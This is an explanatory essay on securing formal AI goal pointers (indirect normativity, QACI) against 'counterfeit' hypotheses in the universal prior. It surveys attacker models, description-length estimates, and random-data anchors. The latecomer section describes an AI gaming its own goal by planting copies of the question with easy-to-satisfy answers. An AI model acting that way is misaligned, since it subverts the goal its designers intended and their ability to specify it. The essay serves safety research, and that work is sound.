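# Protecting formal value pointers against counterfeit humans

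## How a formal goal points at one person, and what a counterfeit is

A value pointer is a mathematical definition that picks out a particular person's judgment and makes it the goal of an AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity. Because the designers don't fully know what is good, they specify whose considered opinion should settle it. *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. This definition is exact even if nobody carries out the reflection, just as "the 10^100th digit of pi" is exact even though nobody knows the digit.

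A formula cannot refer directly to a person such as "the writer". It can only refer to data the person left behind, such as a brain scan or a file on a disk, and then to whatever best explains those data. The intended hypothesis is that the data come from our world, with the real person in it, and the pointer then leads to that person's answers. Other explanations also fit the data, and some contain agents who reproduce the data on purpose so that the formula will pick up the answers they choose. Such an explanation is a counterfeit, and those agents are the attacker. Securing a pointer means making sure that counterfeits carry far less weight than the intended hypothesis.

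### Weighing explanations by length

The usual tool for ranking explanations is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior: a probability distribution over data that weights every program by 2 to the minus its length in bits. The probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p on some fixed general-purpose computer. A hypothesis, in this setting, is a program that produces the data and then whatever comes after them. The number of bits in the shortest program that produces something is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity.

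Two programs both print output that starts with the ten bits 0101010101. One is 20 bits long and amounts to "print 01 forever". The other is 32 bits long and amounts to "print 01 five times, then print 1 forever". (The lengths are invented.) Both fit the data perfectly, so their relative probability depends only on their prior weights, 2^−20 and 2^−32, a ratio of 4,096 to 1. If these were the only possible programs, the chance that the next bit is a 1 would be 1 in 4,097.

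When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the one that is shorter by d bits gets 2^d times the weight. A ten-bit difference is a factor of about a thousand, and a twenty-bit difference is a factor of about a million. Only the difference in length matters, so a hypothesis that takes a million bits to write down still outweighs every rival that fits the data if they all take a million and fifty. A hypothesis that leaves k bits of the data to fair coin flips matches them with probability 2^−k, which lowers its weight exactly as much as k more bits of program would.

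Lengths also depend on the computer that runs the programs. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the computer shifts every length by at most a fixed amount. That amount can be large, as Xu (2020) points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Running time, however, does not count against a program. Xu considers how a program might predict what some human types next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, all of Earth, or the entire universe from the beginning of time, with instructions for finding the right keyboard. The universe may well have the shortest description of these, because its initial conditions are simpler than Earth's, although the instructions for finding the keyboard are probably long. Xu's remaining candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs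 what the human types in their simulation. This program fits the data as well as the others do, but its output depends on those inhabitants as well as on the person. If their universe is simpler than ours, it might even be the shortest program of the four.

### Two pointer designs

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) presents what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. His companion post, *formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion under it explain how the construction works.

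The designers collect neuroimaging data from one person and condition a universal prior on them, which means discarding every program that fails to reproduce the data and keeping the rest in proportion to their weights. This yields H, a mathematical model of that person's brain. They then define T, an idealised computer with no limit on time or memory, and consider what would happen if H could use T for as long as it liked. Christiano expects the hypothetical person to begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues, and to work out what should be done from there. The process finally outputs a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number large. The AI's behaviour can affect the number because the people inside the hypothetical can simulate the AI, watch how it reasons and set the number accordingly.

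The AI only has to reason about what the process would output, without anyone ever running it, much as a mathematician reasons about a number too large to compute. One commenter doubted that this would be enough. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data and an instruction to search for the matching data, it would define the same goal, but an AI that could not break the hash could not infer even that torturing people is probably bad by that goal. Christiano answered that the AI could use the models humans already have of one another, or simply ask. This may well solve the problem of an AI that is too weak to understand its own goal, but it does not help if the goal points at the wrong person.

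Leake and Persson (2023), in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, begin with an event instead of a brain. Their design, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), uses what a person would have answered had a recorded question been different. Somebody stores a question on a computer as a string of bits, and later an answer of the same length appears. The formula ranges over programs for whole universes and over procedures for finding the stored question within them. It replaces the question with another, runs the universe forward, then finds and reads the answer in the altered future.

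The replacement question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The answer must be a mathematical expression that evaluates to a function scoring each action available to the AI between 0 and 1. The AI then looks for an action that scores well. Because the answer can refer back to the same machinery, the person can use it to ask further questions, so a long deliberation can run as a chain of short intervals.

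The formula that Leake and Persson suggest also gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. Each additional bit divides a program's weight by four, instead of by two as in the plain universal prior, and a longer running time reduces it further.

### Garbled answers and chosen answers

A pointer can miss its target by accident. In Christiano's design, a program might reproduce the brain scans by modelling the scanner's quirks and a crude summary of the brain, then produce nonsense when connected to T. In QACI, a procedure might find the right question in the right universe but look for the answer in the wrong part of memory. Such accidents are likely to be the norm. An earlier QACI post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, predicts that a method for extracting data from one world will return "garbage" from nearly all others, and expresses the hope that the cases where it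 works will still stand out from the noise.

That hope is reasonable for accidents. Most garbled answers don't parse as mathematics, and those that do should favour unrelated actions and so roughly cancel. This cancelling is the pointer's main protection from accidents, because parsing is a weaker filter than it looks. Leake and Persson rescale the answers found for each location of the question so that they add up to 1, to avoid penalising a correctly located question whose answer is hard to find. A wrong location where only a tiny fraction of the answers are usable therefore regains its full weight.

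Adversarial mislocation takes that protection away. An attacker's answers parse, they are consistent, and they all push toward the same action. Nor does the attacker need a majority. Leake and Persson's simplest way of combining rival scorings is to average them by weight. Suppose just two hypotheses remain, the intended one ahead by d bits, and the attacker gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action 0. By the 2^d rule, the average prefers the attacker's action whenever the real person rates it within 2^−d of the best one. With a lead of 3 bits that is a gap of 0.125, so the attacker could get many actions that the person considers clearly second-rate. With a lead of 20 bits the gap is about a millionth, which hardly matters. And once the lead is gone, the attacker can have practically anything. (Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule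 that would make it harder for scorings to threaten one another.)

A counterfeit could also contain a perfect copy of the real person, answering sincerely. It would still be a counterfeit if someone else controlled the answer by arranging the copy's surroundings to get the answer they want.

### Why a goal is worse off than a forecast

Most writing on hostile programs in the universal prior is about prediction, where such programs are much easier to deal with. In the toy example above, a 0 as the eleventh bit would rule out the 32-bit program. To mislead a forecaster, a counterfeit has to predict accurately for a while and then predict something false at a moment its attacker chooses, and the first false prediction exposes it.

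This limits how often the forecaster can be wrong. Suppose the world is deterministic and the forecaster always bets on whichever next bit has more weight behind it. Each wrong bet then eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with weight 2^−L, where L is its length, and is never eliminated, so the forecaster can make at most L wrong bets. One wrong bet could still be a catastrophe if enough depends on it, but the forecaster does recover.

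A pointer depends on answers to "what would have happened if" questions. Nobody ever replaces the recorded question, and the person never spends a thousand years thinking with an unlimited computer, so no observation will ever contradict a hypothesis that gets these answers wrong. Leake and Persson's formalisation is explicitly one-shot, with a fixed set of observations and a single action, so the hypotheses keep the weights they have when the identifying data are complete.

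Collecting more data beforehand helps only against counterfeits that cannot match the additional data, and an attacker with a good enough simulation of the person can match as many brain scans as the designers take. Making the AI more capable doesn't help either. When an AI's pointer leads to a counterfeit, its goal is by definition whatever the attacker answers, and better reasoning lets it work out that answer more reliably. This differs from a forecaster that trusts a counterfeit, which is making a mistake that more evidence or better reasoning can correct. The AI could still ask the real person for an opinion, as Christiano suggested, and get an honest one, but that opinion would tell it about the intended hypothesis, which no longer determines its goal.

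### Four attackers

Four months before he published his pointer, Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that whoever simulates a human subject may be able to control what a formal specification of that human produces. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether such attacks are possible, because nothing can compute the universal prior, so agents living inside programs can neither use it nor, strictly speaking, simulate anybody who does. This objection has some force against attackers who must work out from another universe how someone will use the prior, but much less against an attacker in our own world, who can read the formula.

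Attackers differ in how they get hold of the identifying data, and a defence that defeats one of them may leave another untouched. Four cases cover most of the ground:

- The guesser cannot see our world. It lives in some universe with a short description, suspects that somewhere a universal prior is about to decide something important, and tries to output the data that the prior's user will feed in. Christiano describes the method in a discussion of *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The attacker samples civilisations at random and collects the inputs to which they apply the prior. It favours inputs for which the prior in use gives the attacker's own universe a high probability, and those whose outputs are worth corrupting. Then it writes one of these sequences out. With enough computing power it could do this by direct simulation. Otherwise Christiano imagines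 a scientific project lasting billions of years. Whatever the guesser cannot predict, it pays for bit by bit.

- The outside simulator also lives elsewhere, but it runs a simulation of our world and copies the data from there. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, gives the standard example. A superintelligent agent called Mu, in a purely hypothetical universe, wants to influence ours, so it simulates the environment of Kappa, an AI that we have built. Kappa cannot tell in advance whether it is in our universe or in Mu's, and has to take the second possibility seriously.

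- The latecomer lives in our own universe, after the data exist. It has no need to guess or simulate anything, because it can take the data from an archive. Its counterfeit uses the true laws of physics and the true history of Earth, and so shares nearly all of its length with the intended hypothesis; the two differ only in where they look for the person. The most worrying latecomer is the AI itself. If its goal is whatever answer the formula finds, it has a reason to fill the future with copies of the question, each followed by an answer that is easy to satisfy. Leake and Persson give preference to matches that are closest in time partly to stop attackers from planting copies of their own.

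- The replica builder makes physical copies of Earth, people included, out of ordinary matter. It lets events in each copy run until the identifying data appear and then takes control of the answers. A test that looks for simulations, or for unusually heavy computation, has nothing to find here, since a replica runs on the same physics as the original and at the same cost per second. The attacker pays in matter and time instead. It also has to make its copies so numerous, or so conspicuous, that a short description leads to one of them more readily than to the real Earth.

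## What a counterfeit must pay in description length, and whether it can

A pointer's safety depends mostly on how many bits shorter the intended hypothesis is than its best counterfeit. Nobody can compute this difference, because no program can compute description lengths in general, so the debate relies on rough estimates. Christiano started the debate in 2016 with an informal account of what the universal prior contains. He concluded that when somebody uses the prior for an important decision, programs controlled by agents probably make up the largest part of it, perhaps by far. Four years later, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* added numbers to the argument.

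### The two bills

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), an essay about consciousness, splits a theory of one's observations into a physical model of the world, a rule that turns a region of space-time into observations, and a pointer to the right region. The same split works for the data behind a value pointer. The intended hypothesis needs bits for:

- physics, meaning the laws of our universe and its initial conditions;
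- location, meaning where and when the disk or the scanner sits;
- the bridge rule, which says how events at that place become the recorded bits.

Christiano expects the location and bridge rule to require long descriptions. A program that generates what a camera records has to describe how the camera works and how it moves through space, and even picking out Earth from among the planets adds some length. The essay on consciousness gives another reason. A rule that reads a computation off physics has to interpret electrical components as logic gates, the gates as machine code, and so on, and every layer adds length. Reading a file from a disk requires several such layers.

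A counterfeit run from another universe has a different bill:

- the attacker's own universe;
- an output channel, meaning a procedure for reading a string out of that universe;
- willingness, meaning the improbability that the inhabitants would do this at all;
- the target, meaning the choice of whose data to imitate.

Xu estimates the description length of the universe using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a procedure that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are a guess based on much simpler patterns. Ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and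 twelve are enough for one that copies itself in a related game.

Agents that evolve inside a program add nothing to its description length. If they predict honestly and later turn hostile, the program needs no extra code for the betrayal, because the agents decide on it themselves. The only added length comes from how unlikely that decision is. A plan that a civilisation adopts with probability 1/1000 adds about ten bits. This answers the common objection that a program which turns hostile must be longer than one which stays honest, since the objection assumes that someone has to write the betrayal into the program.

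The attacker has a real advantage in the output channel. A pointer's designers put their disk wherever was convenient, without considering how many bits it takes to describe the location. The attacker can study its own physics, find the shortest ways to extract a string from its universe, and write its message there. It can also use many channels at once.

### The anthropic update

The counterfeit would fail if the attacker chose its target blindly. Let I be the total length of the intended hypothesis. An attacker who picked data streams to imitate at random, in proportion to their weight in the universal prior, would pick ours with probability of about 2^−I. Specifying the target would then take about I bits, and the rest of the counterfeit's description would make it longer than the intended hypothesis.

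The anthropic update is the attacker's way of choosing better. It goes like this:

1. The inhabitants discover that their universe has a very short description in some programming language.
2. They infer that anyone who defines a universal prior with that language gives their universe a lot of weight, and so is open to influence from them.
3. They survey the worlds they care about for people who use such a prior to make an important decision.
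4. They imitate only the data that those people feed in, and ignore all other data.

Suppose a fraction f of data streams, counted by prior weight, passes this test. Restricting the choice to those makes each of them 1/f times as likely, so the target now costs I − A bits, where A = log₂(1/f) is the size of the anthropic update. Adding up the bill gives

counterfeit − intended = universe + channel + willingness − A.

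The result no longer depends on the length of the intended hypothesis. Christiano makes the same point about predictive success, arguing that no distribution predicts the data better than the distribution of those data, averaged over all the places where people use the prior for important decisions. The intended hypothesis lacks this advantage because its description of a place in the universe doesn't reflect that the place matters.

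In an example with invented numbers, the intended hypothesis takes 300 bits for physics, 200 for location and 100 for the bridge rule, so I = 600. The counterfeit takes 100 bits for its universe, 40 for its channel and 20 for willingness, a fixed length of 160 bits.

| Anthropic update A | Target (600 − A) | Counterfeit total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 560 | 720 | intended ahead by 120 bits |
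| 150 bits | 450 | 610 | intended ahead by 10 bits, about 1,000 to 1 |
| 180 bits | 420 | 580 | counterfeit ahead by 20 bits, about a million to 1 |
| 500 bits | 100 | 260 | counterfeit ahead by 340 bits |

The anthropic update decides the result. Even halving the description length of the attacker's universe changes the winner only in the second row.

Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language that suits a given attacker, which adds 20 to 30 bits to A, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with, which adds another 10. If A were only those 30 to 40 bits, the intended hypothesis would win easily. But these figures count only universes in which somebody already uses a universal prior, and most data streams come from places where nobody does. In a later exchange, Christiano pointed out that a camera which guides a robot's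 decisions is no simpler to locate than any other place on Earth, only more important. As an example, he suggested that one stream in a quadrillion might be important, which adds 50 bits. If these factors are independent, A is 80 to 90 bits. The simplest universe in Xu's range takes 10 bytes, or 80 bits, including the channel, and willingness adds ten more. The two hypotheses are therefore roughly tied, but each of these estimates could be wrong by more than the margin between them.

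*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) notes that Solomonoff induction leaves open which universal machine, or programming language, is used to measure description length, and that malign-prior arguments give reason to think the choice matters. Designers could try to pick a language in which no universe with hostile inhabitants has a short description. But they would need to know a lot about hostile universes, while an attacker only has to identify the languages people actually use.

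### Can the inhabitants find the channel?

Michael Cohen, who answered Christiano in 2021, denied that counterfeits make up most of the prior. His main objection is that a universe's inhabitants have no evidence about where its output comes from or how to affect it. He pictures a computer that runs a universe on its work tapes and has a separate, write-only output tape. The instructions for the output tape are independent of those that run the universe, and for every machine that writes a 1 at some point, there is an equally likely one that writes a 0. A conspicuous spot in the inhabitants' world is therefore no more likely to be the output channel than any other, so they would have no evidence to justify building a beacon there.

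Christiano replied that Cohen was thinking of output rules far too simple to be relevant. Suppose our universe turned out to be a Game of Life. A dataset on Earth would be the magnetisation of part of a hard drive moving through space, and no rule like "write a 0 whenever a cell has three live neighbours" could read it. A program that could read it would need a lot of extra machinery. Some programs with that much machinery would instead read the highest-energy events in the universe's history, or a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, and the inhabitants could manipulate those. They wouldn't need to know which rule was in force. They could ignore the rules they can't affect, influence the output of as many of the others as possible, and still be a likelier source of the data than one old camera.

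Christiano seems right about this, since the attacker's hypothesis only has to be compared with the intended one, which has an awkward channel too. But his reply shows only that the attacker's channel takes fewer bits to describe than our location and bridge rule. The attacker also has to choose a target, and the reply settles the matter only if specifying that choice takes few bits. Christiano thinks it does, because the number of bits is just the logarithm of the number of predictions the attacker wants to influence, which he calls a rather small number.

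Cohen's next objection is that the inhabitants may have a motive not to deceive the user. If they believe that their universe is running because somebody finds its output accurate, then a false output may end the run. A faction that wanted to betray the user would be risking everyone's existence, and the rest of the civilisation would presumably stop it. Christiano thinks this is bad metaphysics, and in any case he has in mind universes whose channel has not yet emitted anything. The objection is even weaker for a value pointer, because no observation ever contradicts a false answer to a counterfactual question. Even an inhabitant who accepts Cohen's picture would therefore have little to fear from giving one.

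The attacker also needs computing power to simulate or reason about enormous numbers of civilisations, and it could use that power directly on things it values. Xu replies that the computation required is fairly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, but concedes that the requirement would rise if the outcome depended on precise historical detail. Rival attackers with opposed values might also cancel one another out and, foreseeing this, not try. Xu answers that a hundred equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1 percent and gain on average a hundredth of the prize, which may still be worth having. Christiano argues from equilibrium that as long as the prior is mostly free of manipulation, a newcomer gains a lot of influence by manipulating it, so attackers keep entering until the returns are poor, and by then they hold most of the weight. This assumes that manipulation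 takes few resources, which is the point in dispute.

### An honest program can make the same update

Cohen's best argument is that a program can make the anthropic update without a civilisation evolving inside it. It could contain the instruction "find data that someone feeds to a universal prior for an important decision" and output what it finds. Such a program gets the whole discount A without containing anybody who wants to deceive. For a value pointer, it belongs on the intended side because it leads to the real person. It needs as many bits as the attacker to choose among the same targets, so those bits cancel too. The comparison is then between the number of bits needed to write the instruction and the number needed to grow a civilisation that will think of it.

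Cohen roughly estimated 18 bits for agents to emerge, 18 for the output not to have started before they do, 40 for them to guess a channel correctly, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data and 5 for them to decide on a betrayal. That makes 96 bits, against 30 for the direct instruction, though his range for the direct instruction ran from 18 to 100. After some argument he lowered the 40 to 25, which still leaves the direct instruction 51 bits shorter. Christiano objected that the counterfeit program only has to look for some pattern that agents can engineer, and that such a pattern is almost certainly easier to specify than "important decision". Cohen's first impression was that the two were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He also implied that only about one civilisation in a million tries to deceive anyone, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

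This limits the advantage the anthropic update can give. Xu estimates that the facts that mark a decision as important, and as one that uses this particular prior, amount to at least a megabyte. If A were eight million bits, no honest hypothesis that merely describes a location could compete. But if the instruction can be written in k bits, some honest program trails the attacker by at most k bits, however large A is. In the example above, with k = 60, the honest program beats the counterfeit by 100 bits in every row of the table.

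### The sealed room

An honest program that looks for important decisions will find anything that looks like one. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* illustrates this problem with a case close to a value pointer. A person will sit in a sealed room, think for a year, and then write down some bits. The designers don't want to wait, so they give a predictor a string of sensor data and ask it to predict what the person will write.

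An ordinary Solomonoff predictor is vulnerable to the anthropic update. Taylor supposes that someone repairs this with a naturalised predictor, which treats itself as part of the world and so makes the update itself. Alien civilisations can then attack by simulation warfare. They use some of their resources to guess the designers' sensor data, build many predictors of the same kind, and feed them the guessed data followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the designers' system. If they guess well, aliens will have built most of the predictors that ever receive the data. Better reasoning doesn't protect against this attack, because a predictor that reasons correctly about which of them it is will predict the alien message.

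Taylor argues that telling simulated rooms from real ones would not stop the aliens, because they could use real planets. Acting as the replica builder, they could set up "zoo" Earths in some of the many galaxies, make them resemble planets where life arose naturally, and use nanobots to influence what the person in the room writes. The aliens would then choose the message on most physical Earths.

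Wei Dai worked out what such copies cost in a comment that Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Suppose the attacker's universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in how it began. The real Earth costs

K(laws) + K(our initial conditions, given the laws) + K(location of Earth),

where K is description length. A copy costs

K(laws) + K(their initial conditions, given the laws) + K(location of the copy).

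Neither expression includes any bits for the attacker's technology or intentions, because these arise as the universe runs. If the initial conditions are about equally simple and the copy is no harder to locate than the original, each copy has about the same weight as the real Earth. Dai imagines a trillion copies, which together would have about a 40-bit advantage over the real Earth, since a trillion is about 2^40.

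Dai's argument requires that civilisations like ours fairly often go on to build copies. If only one in a million does, the copies' 40-bit advantage falls to 20 bits. The advantage is also limited because the weights of all the places in a universe can't add up to more than the weight of the universe. A trillion equally weighted copies must therefore each take at least 40 bits to locate, and adding copies stops helping once they are harder to locate than the original. In the example, Earth's location and the bridge rule take 300 bits to specify, so this limit still leaves the attacker a lot of room. The honest program's 100-bit lead doesn't help either, because the program itself now locates a copy.

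Some of these copies matter less than the original, because whoever controls the real Earth may go on to control a large part of the universe. In the discussion of Taylor's post, Kosoy argued that an agent with the right goal would therefore act as if it were on the real Earth, even while thinking it probably isn't. But she added that this doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent learns its goal by observing a person, an attacker who can corrupt its beliefs about that person can corrupt the goal. The same applies to a value pointer, which can't use the person's values to discount the copies until it has found the person.

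### The same attack without the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes almost no use of description length. In the paper's example, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether the president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to their demands. War looks like the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a pivotal moment takes few resources and that there may be millions of such simulations for every real case, so it concludes that it is probably in one. The simulator is probably someone who wants to influence real oracles and who shares the aliens' values, if those happen to be more common than human values. Such a simulator would show the oracle a president who approves after a surrender and disapproves after a war, so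 the oracle predicts that surrender will earn approval.

In this version the attacker wins by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's it could win with one simulation in an easily described place. Matolcsi regards the universal prior as one way of assigning weights when the universe is infinite and counting no longer works. If that is right, designers can't escape the problem just by replacing the universal prior with some other way of weighing hypotheses, because any method that gives significant weight to simulations has a version of it.

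Matolcsi blames the failure mostly on asking for probabilities instead of expected values, because a decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute. This is a good answer for an oracle whose users know what they want, but for a pointer it runs into Kosoy's difficulty. Matolcsi also doubts that the argument will matter much in practice for some time, since a truthful oracle is hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

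### Reasoning about a prior that nobody can compute

All of these attackers need to know something about how their victims weigh hypotheses. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who doubts that beings inside a program can reason about an uncomputable prior, makes two further arguments, one of which is about delay. If the attackers simulate a world in which somebody runs candidate programs, including the attackers' own universe, the copy inside the simulation always lags behind because each level has to simulate irrelevant galaxies too. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the user reads the attackers' channel, that moment is in the attackers' own past and they can no longer affect it.

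The other argument is that nobody can use the universal prior itself, and a practical substitute would favour programs that run quickly. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years before it outputs anything would get little weight under such a substitute. So the attackers can't predict the universal prior well enough to benefit from influencing it, and they can't influence the priors they can predict.

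One reply was that people constantly manipulate processes they can't reproduce. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness it will look for, even though the expert couldn't reproduce the government's workings. On this view, the attackers approximate the prior as well as they can, and theorists may assume that they do it well. nostalgebraist answered that a small error sometimes changes the nature of a problem. The layer of air next to a wing is very thin, but a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

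For forecasting systems that people might really build, nostalgebraist has a strong case, and Christiano himself doubts that the problem will matter much in practice. But nobody has to run a value pointer's formula, so it can refer to the universal prior, including its slow programs. The designers are counting on the AI to reason successfully about the result. If an AI in our universe can work out what the formula favours, an attacker with a larger universe and more time presumably can too. Christiano similarly thought that an agent which judges actions by their consequences might be safe, but that one which defines its goal by applying Solomonoff induction to its experiences, for example to learn about a human, would again be vulnerable.

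### What Wyeth grants and what he doubts

Wyeth used to think that the universal prior was right about hostile simulators, and that if it gives them serious weight, so should we. He has partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Its observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. Specifying that they come from a device somebody built takes extra bits, but a hypothesis about attackers who care only about decision makers needs few of those bits. Wyeth therefore thinks the question is whether describing the attackers' physics takes more bits than pointing to our planet, and he can't tell whether it does.

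He still doubts that the attack works, because it asks so much of the attackers' universe:

- It has to be simple and yet produce intelligent life without outside help. If the program has to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use the same description to find us directly.
- Life has to appear fairly early, since it may take many bits to point to a very late time. (Wyeth credits this to Abram Demski.)
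- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never touch, which Wyeth thinks may be a philosophical mistake.
- They need a lot of computing power, and perhaps an agreement with other attackers. Such an agreement may be hard to reach if none of them can compute the prior they are all trying to influence.

Our universe also has to be computable, and preferably simple, or the attackers will need far more simulations to include it. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

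Many of these conditions depend on whether simple universes tend to fill up with powerful civilisations, and if they do, several of the conditions hold together. Most of them don't apply to the latecomer, whose extra description length is little more than the difference in description length between two locations.

Wyeth's remaining reason for comfort is that attackers lose weight over time. Each pivotal moment at which nobody interferes is evidence against them. The number of moments with short descriptions is also limited, so they must eventually become rare, and the predictor should learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation. He admits that this could take many years. Dai thinks it might not happen at all, because attackers can abandon each simulation soon after interfering with it and start a new one from the latest untouched state of the world.

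### The error bound

The idea that time is on the predictor's side rests on a theorem that extends the earlier limit on wrong bets to data with some randomness in them. Suppose the data really come from a computable distribution μ whose shortest program has K bits. The universal prior M includes that program, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · μ(x), up to a constant factor.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

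−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K, up to a constant number of bits.

The left side is the predictor's total surprise at the data, in bits, and −log₂ μ(x) is the total surprise of a predictor that knew the true distribution from the start. The gap never exceeds about K bits, however long the data. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter relied on a version of this bound for a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. That version holds as long as the true program is within those limits.

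The bound limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Another commenter pointed out that an agent with goals can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction, or can lie only about choices that nobody is likely to make. In the third row of the example, the counterfeit is 20 bits ahead. Its first confident false prediction surprises the forecaster by about 20 bits and eliminates the counterfeit. The theorem allows a total of about 600 bits, enough for thirty such errors.

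Against a value pointer one is enough, and because its answers never become data, the surprise that would have eliminated the counterfeit never arrives.

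## Anchoring the pointer in random data

The identifying data alone must exclude counterfeits, and the designers can choose those data. They could use a long random string. In a dialogue that builds up QACI's mathematics step by step, Leake compares the idea to an incantation. Somebody generates a file of several gigabytes, and the formula locates that pattern among all possible computations. Such a string is an anchor because it picks out one place in one possible world. QACI calls its anchors blobs, which are fixed-length bitstrings stored on a real computer.

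A bitstring is appealing partly because it needs no definition in terms of physics. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, which sets out the strategy of the group behind QACI, contrasts blobs of data with diamonds. To make an AI maximise diamonds, designers would have to define a diamond in terms that still hold if our theories of matter change, and Orthogonal thinks this is harder than alignment itself. A file with a causal connection to a human is an easier target. The drawback is that the AI's goal then depends entirely on the human, so if the people behind the blob wanted diamonds, QACI would maximise diamonds.

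### Cutting a blob out of a world

Leake starts with Conway's Game of Life as a toy universe, in which a world-state is the whole grid at one instant. A guess about where the blob is located is a program f that takes a world-state and returns the blob and τ, the rest of the world-state. A second program, g, builds a world-state from τ and either the same blob or a different one.

Suppose a world-state has only twelve cells, 1101 0110 0011, and the blob is 0110. The program f returns cells five to eight as the blob and the other eight cells as τ. Given 1111 and the same τ, the program g builds 1101 1111 0011. When f reads this new world-state, it returns 1111 and τ. Leake and Persson require this to work for every possible blob of the right length, so a pair of programs that can only handle the original string gets no weight.

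A pair that passes gets a weight, which in simplified notation is

weight = S(f, g) × δ(ω) × average over b′ of [ P(ω, g(b′, τ)) / T ].

Here ω is the world-state where f finds the blob, and b′ ranges over all blobs of the same length. The factors are:

- S, the simplicity of the two programs. They share one description, so a fact that both use, such as the format of a hard disk, counts only once.
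- δ, how strongly ω belongs to the stretch of history that the formula is searching.
- P, how much of their past ω and the altered world-state have in common.
- T, the number of steps the two programs take.

The size of τ costs nothing. If it did, every hypothesis would have to pay for the contents of the entire universe.

The weights for one blob usually add up to much less than 1. Their sum measures how easy the blob is to find in a given universe, and it multiplies everything that depends on the location. Different searches can share background information, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory out of physics, and then each search adds only a date and a memory range.

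P is the least finished of the four factors. In Leake and Persson's sketch, one world-state counts as being in another's future if the universe reaches it at a later step, whether or not the earlier state leads to the later one. P therefore can't yet distinguish between an altered world that split off from ours a moment ago and one that split off billions of years ago.

### How long the string has to be

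A program could also "find" the string anywhere by containing it. To discourage this, Leake weights f by its simplicity, so that a program that finds a complex blob in the world gets more weight than one that contains it. Containing a random n-bit string adds about n bits to the program's length.

Requiring f to recover every inserted blob excludes the crudest fake, a program that ignores the world and always returns the same string. But it is easy to build a fake that passes the test for every blob. Its f reads n bits from any location and flips a fixed list of positions, the ones where the original bits differ from the anchor. Its g flips the same positions when it writes. The list takes n bits to write down, so specifying a fake still takes about n bits.

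Specifying the true location takes L bits, the total needed to describe physics, the coordinates and the decoding. Suppose for now that the laws of physics and the starting conditions determine the string, so that a program which runs the universe and looks in the right place needs no further information. The true location then takes n − L fewer bits to specify than the written-in string if L is smaller than n, and L − n more bits if L is larger. In the invented example from the previous section, L was 600 bits, so with a 400-bit anchor the true location would take 200 more bits than the written-in string.

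This only works if encoding the string adds to a hypothesis's complexity. A character in Leake's dialogue suggests letting the shared background information draw on other data that the designers supply. Leake rejects this because programs could then return those data as constants without becoming more complex.

Copies of the random data could also arise by accident. Suppose the observable universe has had room for about 10^120, or 2^399, elementary events, and that a copy could begin at any of them. A random n-bit string matches at any one place with probability 2^−n, so the expected number of accidental copies is about 2^(399−n).

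| Anchor length n | Lead over a written-in string, if L = 600 | Expected accidental copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bits | −400 bits | 6 × 10^59 |
| 400 bits | −200 bits | 0.4 |
| 600 bits | 0 | 2 × 10^−61 |
| 1,000 bits | 400 bits | 9 × 10^−182 |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 7,400 bits | about 10^−2288 |

Numbering all the events takes 399 bits, so coordinates in the observable universe need at most roughly that many. Chance matches become more common if many decoding rules are allowed. There are about 2^d rules of length d, so each extra bit of decoder requires one extra bit of anchor. A 100-bit decoder raises the anchor length at which one accidental copy is likely from 399 bits to about 500.

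The same calculation applies to accidental matches in other universes. Any hypothesis unrelated to the string's origin matches all n bits with probability 2^−n, and the weights of all hypotheses add up to at most 1. All the accidental matches together therefore have an expected weight of at most 2^−n, compared with 2^−L for the true location. With L = 600 and a 1,000-bit anchor, their expected weight is at most 2^−400 times that of the true location. A longer anchor would reduce this already negligible weight, but it wouldn't protect against a bug in the formula or an attacker who has a copy of the string.

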